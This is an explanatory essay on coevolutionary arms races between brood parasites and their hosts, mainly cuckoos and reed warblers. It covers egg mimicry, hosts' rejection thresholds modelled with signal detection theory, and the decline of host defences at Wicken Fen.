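# Mimicry and detection arms races between predators, prey and brood parasites

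## What is an arms race between deceivers and detectors, and what would count as winning one?

Many animals survive or breed because another animal mistakes them for something else or fails to notice them. The deceived animal loses a meal, a brood or its life, and over generations each side's abilities can shape the other's. Biologists have studied such contests most closely in brood parasites, animals that leave their young for another species, the host, to raise. About 1% of bird species breed only in this way. The most familiar is the common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*), which lays in the nests of small songbirds such as the reed warbler.

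### One parasitised nest

A female cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how she visits a nest in the late afternoon, during the few days when the hosts are still laying. Reed warblers lay at dawn and are more often away from the nest later in the day. She removes one host egg, lays one of her own in its place and leaves, all in under ten seconds. Birds that raise their own young take between 20 and 103 minutes to lay. In *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) filmed cuckoos at the nests of Oriental reed warblers in northern China. Laying took 5.3 seconds on average with a host present and 8.2 seconds without one. The hurry makes sense because hosts attack, and ornithologists have found dead cuckoos under the nests of larger warblers.

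The host now has the usual number of eggs, one of them foreign. It can incubate the foreign egg with the rest or reject it. Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, describe how hosts reject eggs. Some carry the egg off in the bill, whole or pierced, some bury it in the nest lining or build a new nest on top of the clutch, and some desert the nest. When the foreign egg is a good imitation, a host trying to reject it sometimes throws out one of its own eggs and keeps the cuckoo's.

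If the host accepts the cuckoo's egg, that egg usually hatches first because it needs a day less incubation. The chick, naked and blind, then pushes the other eggs and any chicks over the rim of the nest. According to Davies, this starts a few hours after hatching. In great reed warbler nests it starts about two days after hatching, and the instinct typically fades by day five, according to studies cited in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks* (Anderson, Moskát and colleagues, 2009). The paper's own experiment, in Hungary, tested how eviction affects the cuckoo chick's weight by removing the host eggs from 17 nests and leaving 21 as they were. Chicks with nothing to evict were about 2.4 g heavier at three to five days old and about 4.8 g heavier at six to eight days, but the evictors had caught up by fledging.

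The foster parents feed the survivor for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, by which time it may weigh six times as much as either of them. None of their own young from that clutch survive.

### From one nest to an arms race

Suppose some warblers tend to throw out odd eggs and their offspring inherit the tendency. Where cuckoos are common, these warblers raise more young than the others, so egg rejection spreads. Cuckoos whose eggs look slightly more like warbler eggs then lose fewer eggs, so the resemblance improves. This in turn favors warblers that are better at telling the eggs apart. Biologists call this reciprocal, heritable change between interacting species coevolution.

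Species can coevolve without hostility, as flowers and the bees that pollinate them do. Dawkins and Krebs gave the standard account of hostile coevolution in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which leads to a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be an unstable, runaway escalation, or arms race. They classed cuckoos and hosts as an asymmetric race between species, because cuckoos evolve convincing eggs while hosts evolve the ability to recognize them. Rival males of one species instead escalate the same weapons. Selection also need not be equally strong on both sides, and this imbalance is behind what they named the life-dinner principle.

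Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, define an arms race more narrowly, as a faster rate of reciprocal adaptive evolution that arises specifically from the conflict. By this definition, both sides must have evolved in response to each other, so finding a clever parasite or a wary host is not enough to show an arms race.

There is decent evidence that cuckoos and their hosts have each adapted to the other. Davies and Brooke put artificial eggs into reed warbler nests and found that the warblers rejected poor imitations more often than good ones. The warblers threw out even good imitations that appeared before they had begun their own clutch, and they rejected more eggs placed at dawn or after they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. A real cuckoo avoids all these triggers by laying a matching egg very quickly, in the afternoon, during the host's laying period. Species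 that cuckoos cannot use as hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, show little or no rejection of odd eggs. Rejection therefore seems to be a specific response to cuckoos and not general tidiness.

All of this evidence is a snapshot, so it shows that each side has adapted to the other but not how many rounds there have been or whether the pace quickened. Laboratory experiments can test the pace directly. In one that Queller and Strassmann report, a bacterial virus diverged genetically from its ancestor twice as much when its host evolved alongside it as when the experimenters kept the host from evolving.

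Behaviour can also change without evolution. At Wicken Fen in England, the share of reed warbler nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of badly matched artificial eggs dropped from 75% of nests to 25%. Davies calculates that this drop in rejection was too quick for genetic change. It is more likely that individual warblers adjust their defences to the danger, so a rise or fall in detection over a decade or so is weak evidence that the arms race has changed course.

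### Three kinds of deception

Deceivers use different methods. In mimicry, an animal, egg or chick (the mimic) benefits because another animal (the receiver) mistakes it for the thing it resembles, which biologists usually call the model.

In crypsis, an animal or egg resembles its background rather than a particular thing, and the receiver fails to notice it, as when a hunting bird misses a moth that matches the bark it rests on. *Finding a signal hidden among noise*, a review of how predators overcome camouflage, distinguishes crypsis from masquerade, in which the predator sees the prey but takes it for something inedible, as with caterpillars that look like twigs. Parasites can use crypsis too. Several Australasian cuckoos lay dark eggs that seem to be invisible to the host inside its dim, domed nest.

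The cuckoo egg in the warbler's nest mimics something familiar and harmless. The mimic is the cuckoo's egg, the original is the host's own egg, and the receiver is the host parent. The receiver's own species produces the original, which matters for the contest because host eggs can evolve to look less like the cuckoo's. A bird hunting moths has no such influence over the colour of the bark that the moths resemble.

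When the original is dangerous, mimicry usually involves three parties. For example, a harmless fly with yellow and black bands is the mimic, a stinging wasp is the original, and an insect-eating bird is the receiver. The adult cuckoo is also this kind of mimic. Its plumage resembles a sparrowhawk's, which appears to make small birds less likely to mob it. Some small birds can tell the two apart, though, and birds learn this skill from one another.

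The consequences of a mistake differ accordingly. A bird that mistakes a wasp for a fly gets stung, which is worse than missing a meal by avoiding a harmless fly, so caution favours the mimic. A warbler has no similarly cautious option, because it can lose its brood by accepting a cuckoo's egg or lose its own eggs by rejecting too freely.

The categories can overlap. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* discusses a sea slug that lives among toxic algae and has flaps of skin shaped like the algae's filaments. One can accurately describe the slug as mimicking a poisonous organism or as masquerading as a piece of seaweed.

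*Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* argues that a mimic is shaped by how the receiver perceives it and the original, not by likeness as such. Human judgement of a match can therefore mislead. Davies cited the plain brown egg of Africa's red-chested cuckoo as a poor match for the paler, spotted eggs of its main host. Two years later Cherry and Bennett measured the light that such eggs reflect and found aspects of the match that human observers had missed. The closest copy is also not always the most effective egg. Herring gulls in one experiment preferred an artificial egg slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own, and cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than those of their hosts.

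A mimic therefore only has to be good enough to fool its receiver. But a receiver harmed by its mistakes would do best to make none, which is why *Mimicry in motion and morphology* treats the survival of imperfect mimics as an evolutionary puzzle.

None of this requires any animal to understand the trick. Words such as "deceive" and "forgery" describe effects. A cuckoo hatchling cannot see the eggs it pushes out, and its instinct to push fades within days whatever the state of the nest. Wang and colleagues replaced the eggs in a nest with a soft blue stick and found that cuckoos bit it and laid as quickly as they did among real eggs (5.1 seconds for both, against 8.1 in an empty nest). Biting seems to help the bird lay quickly, even if what it bites is not an egg. Cuckoos that laid fast or whose eggs matched the host's well left more descendants, so the match improved over generations without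 any bird intending it. Hosts do often learn, as the warblers' shifting defences suggest, but learning what their own eggs look like is much less than understanding what a cuckoo is doing.

### Who is winning?

Success can be measured by the share of deceptions that work or by the share of nests in which they work, and the two can give very different results. Reed warblers on Davies's English study sites accepted 81% of real cuckoo eggs, but cuckoos parasitised only 22% of the nests there in 1985 and 9% in 1986. The rate for Britain as a whole was 6%, which, multiplied by the acceptance rate, gives about one British reed warbler nest in twenty with an accepted cuckoo egg. At one of the Chinese sites where Wang and colleagues worked, parasitism ranged from 34% to 66% over the years, and the same acceptance rate there would be a heavy burden on the hosts.

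Measuring success also leaves out what each side loses. Davies calculates the host's losses in eggs. An unparasitised reed warbler has four eggs, and a parasitised one that accepts the cuckoo's egg ends with none. One that tries to reject a well-matched egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and also ends with none. In the other 70% of cases it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks, on average, half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5 of the three that remained after parasitism. Rejecting therefore leaves an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs, less than half of what an unparasitised pair has.

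Queller and Strassmann offer a way to put both kinds of score on one scale from 0 to 1. Their first measure looks at the outcome that the two sides dispute. If *z* is the actual outcome and $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ are the outcomes that would suit each side best, the power of side 1 is

$$P_{z1} = 1 - \frac{|z-\hat z_1|}{|\hat z_2-\hat z_1|}$$

Their second measure is based on fitness. Each side's loss $L$ is the proportion by which its fitness $w$ falls short of its best, $\hat w$, so $L = (\hat w - w)/\hat w$. The power of side 1 is $P_{w1} = 1 - L_1/(L_1+L_2)$.

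For Davies's rejecting warbler, the chance *z* that the nest raises a cuckoo is 0.3, where 0 is best for the host and 1 is best for the cuckoo, so the host scores 0.7 on outcome. The host's fitness loss, measured against an unparasitised nest, is (4 − 1.75)/4, or 0.56, and the cuckoo egg's is 0.7, which gives the host a score of about 0.55. (This assumes that a cuckoo egg left in the nest always succeeds, which overstates the cuckoo's chances.) The host therefore wins clearly on outcome but is close to a draw when fitness losses are compared.

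Individual victories also need not benefit the whole class. Queller and Strassmann point out that predators gain nothing if they catch prey so well that the prey dies out.

Winning can also be judged by which side, or which trait, lasts. Feeney and colleagues distinguish contests that continue from contests that one party loses, either because the parasite moves to another host or because one of the two goes extinct. This measure, too, can contradict the others. Cuckoos at Wicken Fen declined over the decade after Davies and Brooke found that warblers there accepted most of their eggs. Better detection is an unlikely cause, since the warblers' defences relaxed over the same period. A host may also keep its defence after driving its parasite away. Many species that no cuckoo now uses still reject foreign eggs. Soler, in work that Feeney and colleagues discuss, interprets this as a sign that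 parasites keep abandoning well-defended hosts for easier ones.

A species that loses a defence once its enemy has gone no longer spends resources on it, but it can be left vulnerable if a similar enemy arrives. Birds on Guam had long lived without predators like the brown tree snake and had lost their defences, and the snake wiped them out after it was introduced.

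## How does a host or a predator decide that something is a fake?

A reed warbler's own eggs vary slightly in darkness and spotting, and a well-matched cuckoo egg may differ from them no more than they differ from each other. Predators face the same kind of uncertainty, since some patches of bark look like moths and some flies look like wasps. Biologists analyse these decisions with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to describe how people pick out a faint signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from noise.

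### One threshold and two errors

Each egg can be given a score for how different it looks, to the host, from the host's idea of its own egg. The host's own eggs mostly score low and cuckoo eggs mostly score higher, so a graph of the scores has two humps. If the cuckoo's imitation is poor, the humps are separate and a cut-off between them sorts the eggs perfectly, but a good imitation makes the humps overlap, and an egg that scores in the overlap could be of either kind.

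A host keeps eggs that score below a cut-off, its acceptance threshold, and rejects those that score above it. When the scores of its own and foreign eggs overlap, it will sometimes reject one of its own eggs and sometimes keep a foreign one. Moving the threshold reduces one of these recognition errors but increases the other, so a stricter host loses more of its own eggs and a more tolerant one raises more cuckoos. To reduce both errors at once, a host needs sharper discrimination or eggs that overlap less in appearance with the cuckoo's.

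In 1989 the American biologist H. Kern Reeve published a general model of recognition. An animal compares an object with an internal standard, or template, and accepts it if the difference is smaller than a threshold. Selection favours the threshold with the best average result, which depends on how often the animal meets genuine items and fakes, and on how much harm it suffers from accepting a fake or rejecting a genuine item. The model predicts that hosts should become stricter as parasitism becomes more common.

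A host that accepts a foreign egg may still be able to see that it is odd. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts*, tested this in southwestern China with Oriental magpie-robins, which cuckoos parasitise there, and white-rumped shamas, a close relative in which they knew of no parasitism. When they put a blue artificial egg in the nest cup, magpie-robins rejected it at 19 of 39 nests and shamas at 8 of 35. At other nests they placed the egg 2 cm outside the cup, because birds instinctively bring stray eggs back in. None of 24 magpie-robins retrieved the blue egg, whereas 13 of 24 retrieved one of their own. About half the magpie-robins would apparently tolerate a blue egg already in the clutch, even though none of those tested would bring one in.

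Twelve of the 24 magpie-robins left the blue egg where it was, which Yang and Zhang interpret as a compromise between the urge to retrieve it and the urge to reject it. The birds' inaction can't be purely a judgement that the egg was foreign, because 10 magpie-robins also ignored their own eggs.

### When does it pay to reject?

Rejection helps a host only if there is a foreign egg in the nest. Let *p* be the share of nests that cuckoos parasitise, *h* the chance that a rejecting host removes the right egg, and *B* the number of young it saves by doing so. Let *f* be the chance that it removes an egg of its own from a nest with no cuckoo egg, and *C* the number of young it loses by that mistake. Rejection pays on average when

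$$p\,h\,B > (1-p)\,f\,C$$

which is the same as saying that *p* must exceed $fC/(hB+fC)$.

Suppose a correct rejection saves three young and a mistake loses one. If the host finds the right egg 70% of the time (*h* = 0.7) and wrongly removes an egg from 20% of clean nests (*f* = 0.2), rejection is worthwhile once cuckoos parasitise more than about 9% of nests (0.2/2.3). If the cuckoo's egg improves until the host does no better than chance, with *h* and *f* both at 0.5, that threshold rises to 25%. Better mimicry therefore protects the cuckoo both by making hosts pick the wrong egg more often and by making rejection less worthwhile.

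Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik did this calculation for reed warblers in 1996, using error rates from their field experiments. In a parasitised nest, rejecting yields the 1.75 eggs already described, and accepting yields none. In a clean nest, a warbler that makes a mistake removes 1.2 of its own eggs on average. If it does this 30% of the time, it keeps an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64 eggs, compared with 4 for a host that leaves its clutch alone. Davies rounds 3.64 to 3.6 and puts the break-even parasitism rate at 19%, though the unrounded figure gives about 17%.

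Except on the fens in 1985, the English and British parasitism rates given earlier are well below the break-even rate, so accepting a good imitation was usually the better policy. The warblers did accept 97% of the well-matched artificial eggs. However, this agreement depends on an assumed 30% error rate for clean nests. Davies and his colleagues measured errors in nests with a foreign egg and assumed that warblers would make them as often in nests without one. If warblers make errors half as often in clean nests, the break-even rate falls to about 9%, which is roughly the parasitism rate on the fens even in the year when it was lower.

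The result also depends on *p*, the chance of parasitism at the particular nest. Seeing a cuckoo on the nest should sharply raise a warbler's estimate of *p*. According to Davies, warblers that had seen a stuffed cuckoo there rejected good imitations in 56% of cases. All of them should have rejected if seeing a cuckoo meant it would certainly lay, but cuckoos sometimes inspect a nest without laying in it, so some restraint makes sense.

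### Why rarity protects a mimic

The inequality treats *h* and *f* as fixed, but a host can change both by moving its threshold. Suppose, again for illustration, that the scores of both kinds of egg follow bell curves of the same width, with the foreign eggs centred *d* standard deviations above the host's own. A threshold at *t* gives an average gain of $pB\,h(t) - (1-p)C\,f(t)$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain is largest at

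$$t^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C}{p\,B}$$

where *t* is measured from the centre of the host's own eggs. As cuckoos become rarer, the logarithm grows and the best threshold moves up, so the host should tolerate stranger eggs. The table gives the results for *B* = 3 and *C* = 1.

| Nests parasitised | Poor mimic (*d* = 2): foreign eggs removed | Poor mimic: clean nests that lose an egg | Good mimic (*d* = 1): foreign eggs removed | Good mimic: clean nests that lose an egg |
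|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 16% | 69% | 31% |
| 5% | 53% | 3% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.3% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

A host that behaves optimally will catch most foreign eggs when parasitism is common and very few when it is rare, even though its eyesight is the same in both cases. The catch rate falls much more steeply for good mimics. At 1% parasitism, the best policy catches roughly one well-matched egg in 700. A rare parasite therefore has an advantage that disappears as it spreads, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

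Predators face the same trade-off, but their errors have different consequences. A bird searching for camouflaged moths wastes a peck at bark when it makes a false alarm and loses a meal when it misses a moth. For a bird deciding whether to eat a striped insect, attacking one that stings may be a worse error than passing up a harmless one.

### How does a host know its own eggs?

The scores above depend on the host having something to compare an egg with. A host could manage without memory by throwing out whichever egg in the clutch is unlike the others. This would work in nearly every natural nest, since the cuckoo's egg is normally outnumbered. In 1975 the American ornithologist Stephen Rothstein tested this idea by altering clutches so that a host following the odd-one-out rule would reject different eggs from a host that knew its own. He concluded that hosts know their own eggs and do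 not simply reject the type in the minority.

The most detailed evidence on how hosts come to know their own eggs is from central Japan, where Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, studied great reed warblers over three breeding seasons. The more an egg stood out, the more often and the sooner the warblers rejected it. They rejected real cuckoo eggs at 61.5% of nests, artificial cuckoo eggs at 74%, and warbler eggs painted light brown at 78.5% and dark brown at 94%. Rejection took an average of 3.7 days for real cuckoo eggs and 1.5 days for dark brown ones. Since nearly every bird could reject a sufficiently strange egg, few if any would accept every egg, and the birds that kept cuckoo eggs probably just had higher thresholds for rejection.

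Females that kept foreign eggs were more often young. Mid-season nesters, which are younger on average than early nesters, rejected only 12 of 37 real cuckoo eggs, while early nesters rejected 27 of 32. To test whether the young birds lacked experience of their own eggs, Lotem and colleagues replaced each new egg with a dark brown one within a couple of hours of laying, until the female had a full brown clutch. Early nesters rejected these clutches at 15 of 19 nests. Since there was no odd egg to spot, they must have been comparing the eggs with a memory, presumably from an earlier year. Mid-season birds rejected the brown clutches at only 9 of 17 nests. Lotem and colleagues then returned one original egg to each female that was still sitting on brown ones. Three of the four early nesters threw out the brown eggs, but only one of the eight mid-season birds did, which brought the mid-season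 total to 10 of 17. In contrast, mid-season birds that had seen their own eggs rejected a single brown egg among them at 12 of 13 nests.

A second experiment tested whether females could learn from a single nesting attempt. Lotem and colleagues let some females incubate their own eggs for several days, removed the clutch, and put a light brown egg into the replacement nest. Among mid-season birds, 20 of 22 rejected it, compared with 22 of 32 that received the egg in their first nest. Older birds showed no improvement. The young females may have improved because they matured between the two nests, but that can't explain the brown-clutch result, where all the birds were at the same stage.

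The experiments did not show pure imprinting. If a young female learns whatever eggs she sees first, one that has incubated only brown eggs should throw out her own egg when it is returned, but none did. Lotem and colleagues suggest that the females had glimpsed their own eggs before the swap, or that they are born with a preference for eggs of roughly the right type. This kind of learning is risky at the chick stage, because a parent may learn from its first brood to recognise the wrong chicks as its own.

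Lotem and colleagues argue that young birds don't learn faster, or reject from the start, because a new breeder does not know how much her own eggs vary, and a strict threshold would make her reject some of them. Young females did lay more variable clutches. Of 24 birds with juvenile tail feathers, 10 had highly variable clutches, compared with 7 of 40 without them. If so, a sensible learning rule will sometimes lead a host to accept a cuckoo egg, and the mixture of rejection and acceptance in the population can be stable. The main alternative explanation is evolutionary lag, in which hosts would do better to reject but have not yet evolved to do so.

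Lotem and colleagues saw very few mistakes, which is a difficulty for their argument. They recorded only one parasitised nest in which the host removed the wrong egg, probably because the local cuckoos had arrived within the previous 30 years and their eggs did not yet match the warblers' well. In unparasitised nests, hosts mistakenly ejected an egg at no more than 14% of nests and deserted at no more than 5%. With a clutch of 4.8 eggs, of which the cuckoo takes one, a 14% error rate would make rejection worthwhile above about 4% parasitism. Local parasitism was higher, at 8% to 21%.

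These figures come mostly from experienced birds, though, and Lotem and colleagues had no way to measure how often young females would err. The inequality can be used to calculate how high that error rate must be for acceptance to be the better policy. If a bird errs equally often in clean and parasitised nests, and the parasitism rate is the 15% that the researchers found in nests they followed from the start, she must err in about 40% of cases, which seems high. If the relevant rate is a regional average of 2%, an error rate of 7% is enough. Lotem and colleagues thought that the regional rate might be much lower than their local one, since cuckoos rarely or never parasitise great reed warblers in some parts of Japan. The explanation from learning costs is therefore plausible, but it depends on two numbers that nobody had measured, the error rate of young females and the regional parasitism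 rate. The young females that rejected painted eggs also had more variable clutches than those that accepted them, which fits the explanation poorly, because a foreign egg might be expected to be harder to spot among variable eggs.

### Which features do hosts check?

Recent field experiments support the idea of a remembered standard and show that it can be fairly loose. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, gave warblers in northeastern China a plain white budgerigar egg, a budgerigar egg with painted black spots, or an egg from another Oriental reed warbler. They added the egg before laying began, when the nest held one host egg, or when it held several. The warblers were no better at rejecting budgerigar eggs with several eggs to compare than before laying, which is evidence against their looking for the odd one out. They rejected the plain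 eggs at all 12 nests before laying and at 13 of 15 with several eggs present, and the spotted ones at 10 of 12 and 10 of 15. These declines may be due to chance.

The birds never rejected another warbler's egg at any stage in 30 nests, so they do not simply remove every egg that appears before laying. This also suggests that these warblers recognise the species' typical egg better than their own. The Japanese birds seem fussier, since they threw out another female's egg in two of three trials when the colours contrasted strongly. Yan and colleagues did not know the age of their birds, so they could not tell whether the standard was learned or innate.

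Barn swallows seem to use spots to recognise their own eggs, which are white with dark red spots. In one part of China, they live alongside cuckoos but rarely receive cuckoo eggs. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*, added white eggs with or without painted dark red spots to swallow nests in two areas of Hainan Island. The swallows rejected the spotted eggs less often in both areas (*P* = 0.023 and 0.049). They did not clearly distinguish round objects from egg-shaped ones, but that comparison was close to significance (*P* = 0.073) and the samples were small, so shape may still matter. Other hosts rely more on background colour or size. Hosts of one African parasite lay eggs with a pattern unique to each female, which gives her a much stricter standard for judging the eggs in her nest.

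### Twenty-seven years at Wicken Fen

If hosts weigh the risk of parasitism, as the threshold theory requires, they should reject eggs less often when cuckoos become scarce. A long study of reed warblers at Wicken Fen has tested this. Brooke, Davies and Noble (1998), in *Rapid decline of host defences in response to reduced cuckoo parasitism*, found that parasitism and the rejection of badly matched eggs both dropped sharply over the first 12 years. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, extended the series to 2012 and added the warblers' other main defence, mobbing, in which they approach a cuckoo with rasping calls and snapping bills.

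The method stayed nearly the same throughout. The researchers put one artificial egg in a nest during laying and counted it as accepted if the birds were still incubating it six days after the clutch was complete. Plain blue eggs and pale grey eggs with brown speckles looked unlike the warblers' own. Green eggs with heavy green spots matched well and served as a control. Some pairs with the matching egg first saw a dummy cuckoo on the nest.

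| Period | Nests parasitised | Mismatched eggs rejected | Matching eggs rejected | Matching eggs rejected after a dummy cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 24% in 1985 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| 1997 | 2–6% | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 2012 | 1% | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

(Published figures for 1985 parasitism vary between 22% and 26%, and the abstract of Thorogood and Davies's paper gives lower rejection rates than its table, 61% falling to 11%. The direction and size of the change are similar in each version.)

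Mobbing fell too, from at least 90% of pairs in the 1980s to 38%. The warblers' responses to dummies of two other enemies hardly changed. They mobbed a jay, which robs nests, at 6 of 12 nests in the late 1980s and 5 of 13 in 2002, and they responded to a sparrowhawk much as before. The number of warblers stayed steady, so a shortage of hosts does not explain the decline in cuckoos.

The fall in egg rejection came almost entirely in the first 12 years. The further drop between 1997 and 2012 could easily be chance (*P* = 0.31). *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences* reports that when cuckoo parasitism recovered slightly, to a little over 5% of nests in 2013 and 2014, warblers rejected experimental eggs at 13 of 74 and 9 of 40 nests, about the 2012 level. These few points establish a large drop in rejection between heavy and light parasitism but reveal little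 about the shape of the curve between them.

A simple change of threshold does not explain why warblers kept obviously foreign eggs. Such an egg is proof of parasitism however rare cuckoos are, so even a tolerant host should remove it. Yet by 2012, four in five warblers were keeping eggs that most of their predecessors would have rejected. They rejected mismatched eggs only slightly more often than matching ones, 19% against 12%, and a higher threshold should have lowered both rates. Many birds seem to have stopped checking, though 3 rejections among 26 nests is weak evidence for that. Thorogood and Davies suggest that more of the population had become naive about cuckoos. In the 1980s a dummy cuckoo on the nest made warblers much more suspicious of matching eggs, but by 1997 it made no detectable difference.

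Removing even an obviously foreign egg may put the host's own eggs at risk. In 1985–86, at least one host egg was damaged or went missing in 8 of 17 ejections. But the artificial eggs were solid resin, which a warbler can't puncture as it would a real egg, so the experiments may exaggerate this risk.

### Flexible birds or changing genes?

A population's defences can decline in two broad ways. Either individuals adjust to what they encounter, or birds that defend strongly leave fewer descendants once the defence is useless, and the inherited tendency becomes rarer. Thorogood and Davies favour adjustment, partly because the early decline was fast. But that argument depends on a genetic model's assumptions about the strength of selection, and birds may also have moved in from elsewhere. They also cite cases of rapid genetic change. The colours of male guppies change when predation relaxes,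 and the egg patterns of some cuckoo hosts have changed within decades.

They put more weight on how much the birds' behaviour varies within a single year. The sight of a cuckoo at the nest raised egg rejection by 35 percentage points in 1985, and watching neighbours mob a dummy raised the share of pairs that mobbed by about 30 points. These changes within a season are comparable to much of the change over three decades. Warblers were also more likely to defend themselves if parasitism was high around the three days when their own clutch was most exposed. By the fitted curve, each extra 10 percentage points of parasitism roughly doubles the odds that a pair will reject a mismatched egg.

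Other populations fall on almost the same curve, with a slope for egg rejection of 7.07 across European sites, against 6.92 at Wicken Fen. An earlier paper, *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, compared four British sites and found the least rejection at two Welsh reedbeds with no cuckoos and the most at Wicken Fen. Rejection was intermediate at Pannel Valley, where cuckoos were often nearby but parasitised no nests in 1995. Warblers disperse too widely between such places for the populations to be genetically isolated, so inherited differences between them are less likely.

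Thorogood and Davies inferred flexibility from differences between birds rather than by following the same individuals as the risk changed. In the 1985–86 data alone, the link between local parasitism and rejection was in the same direction but no longer significant (*P* = 0.11). Only a third to a half of adult reed warblers survive from one year to the next, so most of the birds in each new sample had never experienced the earlier, higher rate of parasitism. Much of the decline could therefore have happened without genetic change, and with hardly any individual changing its behaviour, because new generations learned less. Flexible defence seems clearly the better explanation for most of the decline at Wicken Fen, although the data do not rule out a genetic contribution.

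Learning from neighbours is the best-supported mechanism for the change. *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism* (Davies and Welbergen) showed that reed warblers mobbed cuckoos more after watching neighbours mob a cuckoo, but did not become more hostile to a harmless parrot. Watching neighbours mob a parrot had no effect on their response to either bird. This could explain why defences collapse when cuckoos are rare and there is little mobbing to watch, and why they spread quickly if cuckoos return. Later work at Wicken Fen found that a warbler responds more strongly to its own encounter with a cuckoo when its neighbours have also raised the alarm. Thorogood concludes in a University of Cambridge article that cuckoos have to avoid alerting the whole neighbourhood, not just the pair they are targeting. Hosts may also use clues that cuckoos can't hide. *Direct and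 indirect assessment of parasitism risk by a cuckoo host* (Welbergen and Davies, 2012) investigated whether warblers respond to how close their nest is to a perch from which a cuckoo could watch it.

Not every host adjusts its egg rejection to the risk of parasitism. Jiang, Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection*, put quail eggs into the nests of azure-winged magpies in northeastern China. The magpies rejected them at 13 of 16 nests before cuckoos arrived for the summer and at all 15 nests afterwards, but the difference was not significant. Rejection was already so high that it had little room to rise, and nobody had seen a cuckoo egg in that population for at least three years. Isabelline shrikes also rejected eggs at a constant rate through the season, whereas Daurian redstarts rejected more once cuckoos were present.

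The threshold theory allows for this difference. A host has a reason to be less vigilant when cuckoos are rare only if vigilance does it some harm. A quail egg is larger than a magpie's, so a magpie can hardly confuse the two and loses nothing by always throwing the quail egg out. Reed warblers face eggs much like their own and sometimes throw out their own by mistake.

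## How closely do cuckoo eggs match their hosts' eggs, and what produces the match?

If hosts reject eggs that look unlike their own, cuckoo eggs should come to resemble host eggs over many generations. Common cuckoos have laid in the nests of more than 100 species. In Europe their eggs fall into 15 to 20 recognisable types, most of which resemble the eggs of a regular host. For example, cuckoos that use redstarts lay plain blue eggs, while those that use reed warblers lay greenish, speckled ones. Each female lays only one type. Females that share an egg type and a favoured host form a host race, or gens (plural gentes).

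Many cuckoo eggs don't match, though. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Host Exploitation by Cuckoos in China*, counted 44 host species and ten egg types for the common cuckoo in China and neighbouring regions. The cuckoo's egg matched the host's in 13% of the records and didn't match in 15%. The other records fall in neither group, so these figures can't show how common a good match is. A mismatch may mean that the cuckoo has only recently begun to use the host. The large hawk-cuckoo, for example, lays eggs that resemble the white or pale blue eggs of the white-browed laughingthrush, but it also uses the Chinese babax, whose eggs are deep blue. Liu and Yang think the babax is the newer host. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that hosts produce the match over time, so it isn't evidence that they do.

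### Artificial eggs in real nests

Michael Brooke and Nicholas Davies tested that assumption in Britain and published their main results in 1988 and 1989. They first compared cuckoo eggs in museum collections and found that those of the British host races differed statistically, which supports the distinction egg collectors had drawn. They then put artificial eggs into hosts' nests. In nature, each type of cuckoo egg turns up mostly in the nests of one host, but an experimenter can break this link by giving the same type of egg to several species and different types to the same species.

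Davies reports in his review that reed warblers rejected mismatched eggs at 69% of nests but kept nearly all matching ones. Most of the cuckoo's other regular hosts also rejected mismatched eggs, and the cuckoos that use them lay eggs that match fairly well. Dunnocks rejected no eggs, and the cuckoo eggs in their nests are pale brown and densely spotted, whereas dunnock eggs are plain turquoise. Cuckoo eggs therefore matched better where hosts rejected mismatched eggs, as one would expect if host rejection produces the match.

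*Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* (Drobniak, Dyrcz and colleagues, 2014) reports that reed warblers in southern Poland rejected 3.6% of eggs from another reed warbler's nest and 61.8% of warbler eggs painted plain brown or blue. The corresponding figures for great reed warblers were 13.6% and 92.9%. These rates suggest that if a cuckoo could lay perfect copies of warbler eggs instead of plain eggs, about 2.5 times as many would escape rejection by reed warblers, and about 12 times as many by great reed warblers.

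Cuckoos seem to have shaped their hosts in turn, because hole-nesters and seed-eaters, which cuckoos can't exploit, tolerate odd eggs. Noble later found the same pattern in Namibia. Dark nests might explain why hole-nesters accept odd eggs, but not why seed-eaters with open nests do. If rejection had evolved mainly because birds sometimes lay in the nests of their own species, hole-nesters should reject odd eggs too, since a hole that keeps out a cuckoo still lets in a bird of the owner's size.

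Other results support the same conclusion. In Norway, species that cuckoos can't use were also less aggressive towards a stuffed cuckoo, so they lacked both of the main defences. The 16 suitable hosts tested in both Britain and Norway ranked in much the same order of strictness in each country (a correlation of 0.82), which suggests that the differences between species are fairly stable.

Comparisons within a species provide weaker evidence. Cuckoos do not parasitise wagtails and meadow pipits in Iceland, and these birds rejected odd eggs less often than parasitised populations did. Davies and Brooke first assumed that the difference was genetic. After the rapid change at Wicken Fen, Davies suggested that the Icelandic birds might have the same inherited abilities but no reason to use them.

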